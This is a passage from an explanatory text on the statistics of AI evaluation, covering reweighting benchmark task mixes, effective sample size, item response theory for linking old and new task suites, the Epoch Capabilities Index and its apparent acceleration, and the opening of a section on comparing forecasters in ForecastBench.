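which is the system's score on the target. The sampling probabilities cancel, so it doesn't matter what they were, as long as they are known and none of the target's tasks had a probability of zero. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, applies this to comparisons of two systems while results are still arriving. The evaluator may even change the sampling probabilities during the test, provided each choice depends only on earlier results.

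### What the correction assumes

Reweighting removes the bias on average if the sampled tasks in each stratum resemble the target's tasks in that stratum, and if the sample covers every stratum in the target. Statisticians call these conditions *covariate shift* and *overlap*. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) relies on covariate shift when it defines scores weighted by the mix of requests a model receives in use. It assumes that results for a given kind of request have the same distribution in the test and in use.

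When users or designers select tasks by how the system is likely to do, this assumption fails, and reweighting can even increase the error. Suppose short tasks make up half of the sample but 70% of the target mix, and selection removes half of the long tasks that the system would fail. The system's observed success rate on long tasks is then 46% instead of 30%. The raw score is 63%, close to the true 65%, because the excess of long tasks roughly cancels their inflated success rate. Reweighting corrects the excess but not the inflated rate, and gives 70%.

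The condition is more plausible when analysts can stratify by whatever caused the selection. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, and discarded any rewrite that had lost the information needed to answer. If hard questions survived less often than easy ones, the remaining set would be too easy. Truong and colleagues therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well the tested models had done on them, and restored each group's original share. They had the exact make-up of their target, the original benchmark, and a measure of difficulty for every question in it. Analysts of usage data usually have neither. The correction was meant to cover losses from complex questions and rewriting errors, but not losses from the difficulty of adapting questions to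 particular styles.

### The price in precision

Suppose evaluators have run 100 tasks, 95 short and 5 long, but the target mix is half short and half long. Each short task gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each long task gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, so the five long tasks determine half of the score.

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the resulting loss of precision. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, presents it in a form equivalent to

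effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each task. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 526, so the effective sample size is 10,000/526, or 19. The weighted sample is worth about as much as 19 tasks drawn from the target itself.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the results, as *balance* (2023), a paper on another weighting package, points out. Here they are related, because the heavily weighted tasks are also the ones the system tends to fail. With the success rates available, one can calculate the variance of the reweighted score directly as

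Σ qₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tasks in stratum k. For success rates of 80% and 30%, this gives a standard error of 10.5 points, about the same as 23 random tasks from the target would give. Kish's 19 is therefore a reasonable guide. The five long tasks contribute 96% of the variance, so running a million more short tasks would reduce the standard error only to 10.2 points.

The direct formula can also understate the margin of error when a stratum has few tasks. If the system fails all five long tasks, the estimated variance for that stratum is zero, even though a system with a true success rate of 45% on long tasks would fail all five about one time in 20.

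Reweighting is still worthwhile in this example. The unweighted score would average 77.5% against a true value of 55%, a bias of 22.5 points, while the reweighted score has a standard error of 10.5 points. If the system instead succeeded on 75% of long tasks, the unweighted score would be biased by only 2.3 points, and its typical total error would be 4.6 points, compared with 9.9 for the reweighted score. With this sample, reweighting reduces the expected error only if the two success rates differ by more than about 23 points.

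Evaluators who know the target mix in advance can avoid most of this loss by planning their sample around it. Hait describes effective sample size as useful for diagnosing data already collected, but not a replacement for planning the sample. Jerzy Neyman's classical rule makes the number of tasks in each stratum proportional to the stratum's target share times the standard deviation of its results, divided by the square root of the cost per task. In the half-and-half example, if a long task costs 16 times as much to run as a short one, the best use of a fixed budget is to run about 3.5 short tasks for every long one. A well-designed suite may therefore contain a smaller share of long tasks than the target mix and still need reweighting.

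Hait estimated the savings by repeatedly drawing from published results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The goal was to determine which of two models was better while keeping a separate margin of error for each of the 57 subjects. When the target weighted each subject by its number of questions, sampling in those proportions required a median of 25,485 paired results, 23% fewer than sampling the subjects evenly. When the target gave extra weight to science and mathematics, sampling in target proportions required 2% more than sampling evenly. The savings therefore depend on the target and on how much results vary within each subject.

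### When part of the target is missing

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum with no sampled tasks, because the weight formula would divide by zero. Suppose such strata make up 20% of the target mix and the system succeeds on 70% of the tasks in the rest. Its score on the whole target is then between 56% (0.8 × 70%), if it fails every task in the unsampled strata, and 76%, if it succeeds on all of them. More tasks from the sampled strata would make both ends of this range more precise but would not narrow it.

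Analysts often drop the missing strata and rescale the remaining shares to add up to 100%. In this example they would report 70%. That figure is correct for the smaller target, but using it to estimate the original one assumes the system does equally well on the untested tasks.

The gap is a bigger problem when comparing systems. If a second system succeeds on 60% of the covered part, the first system's 10-point lead contributes 8 points to the difference in total scores, while the missing part could contribute anything from −20 to +20. The true difference is therefore between −12 and +28 points, so we can't tell which system has the higher total score. A system must lead by more than 25 points on the covered part to be certain of leading overall.

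Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the missing tasks are longer than any in the sample, it may be reasonable to assume that the system does no better on them than on the longest tasks it attempted. If it succeeded on 30% of those, the upper end of the range falls from 76% to 62%. A fitted curve like METR's narrows the range to a single number, but only by assuming that success keeps falling with length at the same rate beyond the longest tasks tested.

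### A check on Arena votes

A result that hardly changes under reweighting may still depend on the task mix. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They asked whether Arena's votes separate closely related models more sharply than the ratings predict. In the site's log from April 2023 to August 2024, the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) between two versions of one model were 1.37 times what the fitted ratings implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer.

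This pattern could have arisen if people compared related models on different kinds of prompts than unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues therefore reweighted each pair's votes to match the prompt mix of unrelated pairs, using 24 strata based on difficulty, language, whether the prompt involved code, and conversation turn. The multipliers were 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13, almost the same as before reweighting.

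This makes it unlikely that differences in those four features explain the effect. It is much weaker evidence about whether the prompt mix matters on Arena in general, because related and unrelated pairs had already received similar prompts, so the weights had little to correct. The multiplier for different sizes of a model was 1.09 on the hardest prompts and 1.51 on the easiest, so a large change in difficulty could well have shifted the overall multiplier. The check also covers only the multipliers, not the ratings, so it doesn't show whether a retired model's rating would still be accurate on newer prompts.

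Differences within the strata could also remain. One difficult English coding prompt may be about a web page and another about a database, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Bakshi and colleagues let each model's rating vary across 20 prompt topics on a later set of votes, and the multipliers rose instead of disappearing. But they acknowledge that 20 topics are too coarse to remove all the differences between prompts.

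### Differences that nobody recorded

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) work out how large the error from such hidden differences could be. They divide the shift between a sample and its target into the part that an analyst's features capture and the part those features miss. The missing information may lie outside the text, such as who wrote the task, or it may be in the text but absent from the analyst's numerical summary. For example, a summary based on word counts may not distinguish two problems that use the same vocabulary but require different reasoning.

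A *doubly robust* estimator combines importance weights with a model that predicts each task's result from its features. The analyst averages the predictions over the tasks in the target mix, then uses the weighted sample to correct for prediction errors. The estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right, but both can be wrong if they rely on the same incomplete features.

Lin and colleagues show that the resulting bias is at most

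r × a × b × σ × ν

The data determine two of the five quantities: σ, the typical error in predicting results from the recorded features, and ν², the average squared weight. When the weights average 1, ν² is the sample size divided by Kish's effective sample size. The other three, written here with simpler letters, describe the unrecorded features: a is how much they would improve the predictions, b is how much they would change the weights, and r is how closely those two contributions are related. An unrecorded feature causes no bias if it has no effect on success or has the same distribution in the sample and the target.

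In the example with 95 short tasks and 5 long ones, σ is 0.40 and ν is 2.3. If r × a × b is 0.1, the bias could be as large as 9 points, compared with about 4 points for a half-and-half sample that needed no reweighting. Large weights therefore increase the possible bias from hidden differences and also make the score less precise.

Nobody can estimate r, a and b from the data alone, because they depend on what is missing. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding features that the analyst has and calculating how much their absence matters. This gives a plausible range, as long as the unrecorded features are not much more important than the hidden ones.

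Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using MATH, a set of competition problems, as the sample and two altered versions of it as targets. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, while the other changed the reasoning required. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the version that required new reasoning. The bound reached the true performance once the assumed strength of the unrecorded features was high enough. But they used the true results to find that point, so the experiment does not show that an analyst without those results would have chosen a suitable value.

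The experiment also shows why a high effective sample size can be misleading. Lin and colleagues calculated weights with several language models and word lists. For the version with changed reasoning, most of them gave a ν² close to 1, which implies an effective sample size of nearly 100 for 100 tasks. The sample appeared to match the target because these tools did not detect the change in reasoning. GPT-4.1 detected more of the change and gave a much larger ν². It was also the least affected by unrecorded features.

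Lin and colleagues trained models to perform well in the worst case that the bound allowed. As they assumed stronger hidden features, performance on two real datasets improved, then declined. The best value of r × a × b was about 0.8 for ratings of emotion in sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. In the example with five long tasks, a value near 0.8 would allow a bias of 74 points, and a value near 0.06 would allow 6 points. An evaluator with no basis for choosing between them would learn very little from the bound.

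### Who chooses the target shares?

All of these corrections assume a target mix that someone has to choose. According to Hait, its shares can come from records of use, a policy or an explicit scientific purpose. Even for one firm, reasonable choices can rank two systems differently. Suppose 70% of a firm's jobs are short and take a person one hour, and the rest take seven hours. Short jobs account for a quarter of the working time. System A succeeds on 80% of short jobs and 30% of long ones, and system B on 72% and 42%. A scores higher when the results are weighted by number of jobs (65% to 63%), but B scores higher when they are weighted by working time (49.5% to 42.5%).

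| What counts equally | Share of short jobs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each job | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Each hour of human work | 25% | 42.5% | 49.5% |

A is better if the firm cares about how many requests succeed, and B is better if it cares about how much work gets done. A leads whenever short jobs make up more than 60% of the target mix. Anyone who sets its shares after seeing the results can therefore choose which one comes out ahead, which is a good reason to publish the target mix beforehand.

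The people who build a test usually decide how much each kind of task counts, often by default. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. They argue that users should set the weights themselves, and built an interactive tool for doing so. Their ten test participants could use it to explore how different priorities changed the ranking, but such a study cannot establish whether people know their own mix of work. A firm could consult its logs instead, but these contain only the jobs that staff chose to give the system.

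Another approach is to learn the weights from people's preferences between models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks typically count every question equally, and it adjusts the weights until the ranking agrees with a set of preferences. This may help predict which model people will like, but a question can then receive a high weight because it separates popular models from unpopular ones, even if such questions are rare in real work. The weighted score therefore no longer estimates success on a defined population of tasks.

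The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of weights matters. *BenchScope* (2026) combined six benchmarks with 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed closer to equal, the top model changed in 19% of trials. Hait ranked 15 models on MMLU with equal weight for each subject, equal weight for each question, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. All three weightings gave the same order.

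The two results are compatible. The leading model in Hait's data was about 10 points ahead of the next, and Hait notes that the three targets were deliberately similar. *BenchScope* ranked far more models, so small differences in score could change the leader. Its first set of trials also included some extreme targets. The largest of six weights drawn that way averages about 41%. A ranking is likely to stay the same under a new target if the models' scores are far apart and the targets are similar.

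### When separate results are better than one score

A single score suits a decision with one agreed target, such as a firm choosing which system to buy for a known workload. Separate results by stratum are better when readers have different workloads, when the target may change later, or when plausible targets would rank the systems differently. They are also better when an important stratum has no tasks, because readers can see the gap instead of relying on an assumption about it.

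Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on individual subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy in English differed by no more than 5 points. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.2 points, but the median of the average gap within subjects was 4.7. Almost 30% of all model pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions than on art and sports questions. A buyer interested in one of those subjects could easily choose the wrong model from the overall ranking.

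The drawback is that results for small strata are noisy, and guaranteeing all of them at once takes many more tasks. Hait considers a simple case where the strata are equally important and equally varied. The evaluator keeps a valid interval for each stratum and adds up the widths to get a margin for the total. That margin is at least √J times as wide as one calculated directly for the total, where J is the number of strata. With 16 strata, it is at least four times as wide, and reaching the same precision takes about 16 times as many tasks.

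Evaluators can avoid this drawback by calculating the main score and its margin of error directly for one target mix, and publishing the number of tasks and successes in each stratum alongside it. Readers with other target mixes can then apply their own shares and use the variance formula to check whether the sample contains enough of the tasks they care about.

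## How can old and new task sets be put on one scale?

Reweighting works only if the old and new samples contain the same kinds of task. When a suite becomes too easy, evaluators often replace it with harder tasks that earlier systems never attempted, and then there is nothing to reweight. School examiners face this problem every year, because a new paper needs new questions but its marks should mean the same as last year's. Their solution is to estimate how hard each question is and allow for it when estimating each student's ability. (Forecasting contests make similar adjustments when people answer different questions.)

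### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models for this purpose, in which an "item" is a single question or task. In the simplest model, a system's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the one-parameter model, a system's chance of succeeding at a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The system succeeds half the time when the two are equal, 73% of the time when ability is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 27% when it is lower by 1. The model is called one-parameter because it describes each task with one number, its difficulty. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for Arena votes, with a task in place of the opponent.

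The two-parameter model adds a number a, the task's discrimination:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

The chance of success rises steeply with ability on a task with high discrimination. For a system whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, the formula gives an 88% chance of success if the discrimination, a, is 2 and a 62% chance if it is 0.5. A three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate for questions that a system can answer correctly by guessing.

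METR's time-horizon curve is closely related to IRT. Ability is the logarithm of the horizon, difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length, and β takes the place of a, but is fitted for each AI system instead of each task. The main difference is that METR gets difficulty from human working times, while IRT estimates it from the systems' passes and failures.

The predicted chance of passing a task depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. In the two-parameter model, the predictions also stay the same if an analyst doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination parameter, a. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions. For example, the analyst can fix the zero point by setting the average difficulty to zero.

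When two task suites are fitted separately, their scales have unrelated zero points. Suppose all the tasks in each suite are equally hard, and the analyst sets their difficulty to 0 in both. An old system that passes 73% of the old suite gets an ability of 1, and a new system that passes 50% of the new suite gets 0. If the new tasks are 1.5 units harder than the old ones, the new system's ability on the old scale is 1.5, so it is the better system. The analyst cannot estimate that 1.5-unit difference by collecting more results of the same kind. The two suites need to share tasks, systems, or groups of test-takers known to be equally able.

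### Linking through shared tasks

Suppose the old and new suites share five tasks, whose average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. If the tasks have not changed, the difference comes from the scales' zero points. The evaluator adds 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale to convert it to the old one, so a new system's ability of 1.1 becomes 1.6.

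Suppose one of the five shared tasks leaked into the new systems' training data and looks 2 units easier than it should. The shared tasks' average difficulty on the new scale then falls by 2/5, from −0.3 to −0.7, and the evaluator adds 0.9 instead of 0.5. This overestimates every new system by 0.4 units, even though the other four shared tasks and all the new ones are sound. On a task that a system really passes half the time, the extra 0.4 units raise the predicted success rate to 60%.

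The evaluator can look for a leaked anchor task by comparing the shifts one by one. If four tasks shift by 0.5 and the leaked one shifts by 2.5, the median shift is still 0.5, so using the median or dropping the odd task removes the error. But if three of the five had leaked and each shifted by 2.5, the median would be 2.5. If all five had become easier by the same amount, the results would look exactly like progress, because the data can only show whether anchors have moved relative to each other.

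Even sound anchors leave some random error. If the shifts of individual anchor tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average shift of five tasks has a standard error of 0.22. The same error affects every new system, and testing more systems or adding more unshared tasks does not reduce it.

Tasks with identical content can also differ in difficulty. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 language models on 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. Some problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved by dozens of places. To separate these shifts from the general difficulty of a language, Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the problems as anchors and tested the rest against them. They traced the instability to particular problems rather than whole languages.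 The method assumes that the anchors really are stable, which is reasonable if most translations are good.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The classic failure of shared questions happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American schoolchildren whose reading trend goes back to 1971. In 1986, NAEP reused questions from its 1984 reading test. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial fall in results among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. It was hard to believe that reading had collapsed within two years among the youngest and oldest groups but not the one in between. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that this was apparently the first such abnormality in NAEP's 18 years and that it delayed the results by at least four months.

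NAEP had changed much of the test's design between the two years. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, lists a new definition of the age groups, one testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. The old reading questions also appeared in a different place in the test booklet, with different questions around them.

A panel of experts concluded in 1988 that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the drop in NAEP scores. They suspected that the changes had particularly hurt poorer students, in which case adding one constant to everyone's score could not have made the new scores comparable with earlier ones. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that panel member Jeanne Chall, a Harvard education professor, argued instead that the declines were real.

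In 1988, NAEP tested whether changes to the test could explain the earlier drop in scores by giving the old and new forms to randomly chosen groups of students. Because the groups were random, a difference between their scores measures the effect of the form. For example, if students with the old form scored ten points higher, the evaluators could attribute ten points of the drop to the change in form.

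Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading proficiency had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they thought the changed context probably explained the large drop, although they did not fully understand the 1986 results. NAEP left those results out of its published trend. The best-known advice in Zwick and Beaton's report is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommend that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after the questions have appeared in two consecutive assessments.

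For an AI system, the context of a task includes the prompt, the tools and the software that runs the test. When METR changed this software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same old tasks fell by about a third. With a β of 1, that is a loss of 0.43 units of ability, about as large as the error from the leaked task.

### Linking through shared systems

Evaluators can also run some of the old systems on the new tasks. If these systems average 1.0 in ability on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, evaluators add 0.6 to each ability estimate on the new scale. AI evaluators have an advantage over schools because a stored model does not learn between tests. An old model also cannot have trained on tasks written after its release.

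| | Shared tasks | Shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | How hard each task is for systems of a given ability | Each system's ability, including its prompts and tools |
| What evaluators need | Some old tasks in the new suite | Access to old systems and a budget to run them |
| What commonly goes wrong | Leaks, a changed context, tasks that every new system passes | Withdrawn systems, changed software, new tasks that every old system fails |

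When a system passes or fails every task in a set, the results give only a limit on how hard those tasks are for it. If an old system fails every new task, we know that the tasks are hard for it, but not how hard.

Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 as a shared system on both versions of WorkBench. Its score rose from 49% on the original to 57% on the corrected version, a shift of 0.32 units if the corrections made every task easier by the same amount. For Claude Fable 5, which passed 97.7% of the corrected version, the same shift would change the score by less than one percentage point. But one correction made a previously impossible type of request possible, and a strong system benefits more from that than a weak one. The shift measured with GPT-4 may therefore be too small for later systems.

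Two scales can differ in their unit as well as their zero point. A common solution is to match both the average and the standard deviation of the shared systems' abilities. Suppose these abilities have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale, and an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. The evaluator multiplies each new ability by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and adds 0.5. A new system with an ability of 1.2, one standard deviation above the average, gets 2.0, which is also one standard deviation above the average on the old scale.

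METR's January revision shows why the unit matters. For the seven models in the earlier table of old and new horizons, the average logarithm hardly changed, so a link with a single constant would adjust the horizons by only 4%. But the standard deviation of the logarithms is 27% larger with the new tasks, which reflects the steeper trend. Matching the standard deviations would shrink the new scale and remove most of the difference in slope. That would keep the scale consistent with the old suite, but it would not settle which suite better estimates the pace of progress. METR doesn't need such a link to define its unit, since it expresses horizons in human working time, but comparing horizons across the suites then depends on the length labels being equally accurate in both.

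### Adaptive testing with thousands of models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had an unusually complete set of shared systems. From a public leaderboard with more than 3,000 language models, they kept only those that had answered every question in the five benchmarks they studied. Fitting the three-parameter model to all the questions at once would have taken too much computation, so they divided the questions into groups of at least 100, fitted each group separately, and put the groups on one scale by matching the averages and standard deviations of the language models' abilities. Every link between groups therefore used all the language models they had kept, rather than only a few.

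Li and colleagues used this scale to test models on far fewer questions. In the two-parameter model, a question provides a²p(1 − p) units of information about ability, where p is the system's chance of success. When a is 1, a question that the system passes half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it passes 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.2 for a hundred questions with a 50% pass rate and 0.46 for a hundred with a 95% pass rate.

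ATLAS estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the next question at random from the five most informative ones. It asks at least 30 questions and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS needed only 41 of the 5,600 questions in the bank, and its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157 units.

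This deliberate selection would make a percentage score a poor measure of ability, because strong and weak models would tend to pass a similar share of their questions. It does not bias the ability estimate in the same way, because the estimate accounts for each question's difficulty. However, a test of about 40 questions depends heavily on the recorded difficulties being accurate, so a leak could distort the estimate more than it would in a test of thousands.

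Li and colleagues also checked whether the IRT model suited the data, and found acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks. They had first removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly, and questions on which success was only weakly related to a model's total score. A weak relation can be a sign of a faulty question, but it may also occur when a sound question tests a different skill from the rest. The filtering therefore made it easier for a single ability to explain the results on the remaining questions.

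The difficulty estimates reportedly transfer reasonably well to newer models. Linking benchmarks from different years is harder because few models have scores on both the old and new tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for linking benchmarks despite these gaps. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item, with the formula

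score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the two-parameter formula with a percentage in place of a pass or a failure. Using whole benchmarks loses detail, but it allows Ho and colleagues to include many tests without published results for individual questions.

Their data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, and estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

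WinoGrande sets the zero point and unit of the scale, while models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. An easy benchmark and a very hard one may have no model whose scores on both are informative, because weak models fail the hard one and strong models pass the easy one. In that case, the method connects them through a chain of models and benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, and errors can accumulate along the chain. When Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, the capability estimates changed very little. This is a useful check on the choice of zero point and unit, but not on the links between benchmarks.

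Other checks are more informative. The predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random part of the benchmarks, the median estimate of frontier progress was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full data, and most estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also estimated capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and benchmarks that those developers don't report. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, but chance could explain the difference.

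The estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is weaker support than it looks, because newer models do better on almost everything. Two measures that both rise over time will correlate even if they depend on rather different skills.

The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the tasks. If someone splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the same questions count roughly twice as much in the fit. The index thus puts systems on a common scale without defining the target population of tasks that the scale represents.

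### Does the acceleration depend on the choice of benchmarks?

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the twofold threshold they had used to detect an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend combining it with other evidence.

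A later analysis by Epoch AI used the ECI's current scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data up to December 2025, the rate of improvement rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, with the change again falling in April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

The timing of the apparent acceleration is a reason for caution. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list appeared in April 2024 or later, so an error in linking these to the older benchmarks would change the estimates at around the same time. Ho and colleagues also think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

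A direct test would remove one kind of benchmark at a time, such as all the mathematics benchmarks, and recalculate the acceleration. The random removals are not such a test, because they concern the average yearly gain rather than the acceleration, and a random subset tends to keep a similar mix of subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by repeating the analysis with other measures in place of the ECI.

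| Measure | What it contains | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many different benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizons (version 1.1) | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Competition and research problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

For the three measures that accelerate, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, start at a higher level and improve two to three times as fast. The ECI and the mathematics index agree partly because the mathematics index includes several benchmarks that Ho and colleagues also used. METR's tasks were not among their 38 benchmarks, so they provide a more independent check.

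WeirdML V2 could be an exception. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. So although a single line fits the results best, this is weak evidence that progress in this setting did not speed up.

The acceleration still appears when progress is measured on mathematics or software tasks instead of the full index. But developers have deliberately tried to improve performance in these areas, and training is easier there because a program can check the answers. None of the four measures isolates work such as writing or interpreting images, so the evidence for a general acceleration in capability is much weaker than the evidence for one in mathematics and programming.

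### Why old scores change

Each update of the ECI re-estimates all capabilities and difficulties, so new results can change the scores of old models. Two Epoch AI tables, one with data to December 2025 and one from 1 September 2026, give the following scores.

| Model | Earlier table | Later table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
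| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Most of these changes are small compared with the margins of error, and some may have arisen because the earlier analysis included models released before 2023. They can still affect comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 in the earlier table and trails it in the later one, and its lead over o1 shrinks by 11%. The scores used to calculate a trend should therefore all come from the same edition.

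Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because they define the scale. They serve as shared systems that link each edition to the last. If newly added benchmarks happened to suit GPT-5 poorly, its score would stay at 150, the scale would stretch to compensate, and other models of similar strength would appear to have improved.

### When one ability is not enough

All these linking methods assume that a single number can represent a system's ability on every task. This implies that tasks should have roughly the same order of difficulty for every system, even if some systems are more able than others. The assumption is often good enough for systems built in similar ways, whose different skills improve together, but it can fail for a new kind of system.

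Suppose each older system is equally good at recalling facts and at reasoning. A new kind of system matches an older system with an ability of 0 at recall, but is 2 units better at reasoning. All tasks have a difficulty of 0, so the new system passes 50% of recall tasks and 88% of reasoning tasks.

| Suite | Older system passes | New system passes | New system's estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
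| Half recall, half reasoning | 50% | 69% | 0.8 |
| All reasoning | 50% | 88% | 2.0 |

An evaluator who links the suites through older systems would find a perfect match, because each of those systems has the same ability on both. Yet the new system's estimated progress is two and a half times as large on the second suite. The link correctly adjusts for difficulty, but the gain still depends on how much of each suite requires reasoning. Linking through shared tasks has a similar problem. If the shared tasks all require recall, the unshared reasoning tasks will look easier than before, even though they have not changed.

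Reasoning models may be a real example. They are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, so if newer benchmarks test those skills more than older ones did, part of the ECI's acceleration could reflect the change in benchmark content. Comparisons with other measures do not rule this out, because the measures that show acceleration also concentrate on mathematics and programming.

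There is some evidence that a single score misses differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second factor behind the scores, which combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

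Evaluators can check whether a single scale fits by comparing predicted and actual scores separately for each kind of task and each kind of system. If reasoning models consistently beat their predictions in mathematics and fall short elsewhere, no single ability estimate fits both results, so choosing better shared tasks or systems to link the old and new sets will not help. Evaluators can instead estimate a separate ability for each kind of task, but each scale then needs its own shared tasks or systems.

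## Can forecasters be compared when they answered different questions?

A forecasting question stops being a test once people know the answer, so the organisers of a forecasting contest can't reuse old questions as anchors. They have to link one period to the next through forecasters who took part in both. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, depends on such links to compare AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and today's leading AI systems have answered different ones.

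### Questions and scores

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects questions every night from nine sources and releases a new set every two weeks. Each set now contains 500 questions. Half are *market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from four sites where people bet on or forecast events. The other half are *dataset questions*, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year, generated by software from templates and public data. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years ahead.

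Asking systems only about future events keeps the answers out of their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists many ways later information can leak into tests on past events. With new questions, though, systems released a year apart rarely answer the same ones.

The basic measure is the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability:

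(f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If an event's true chance is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

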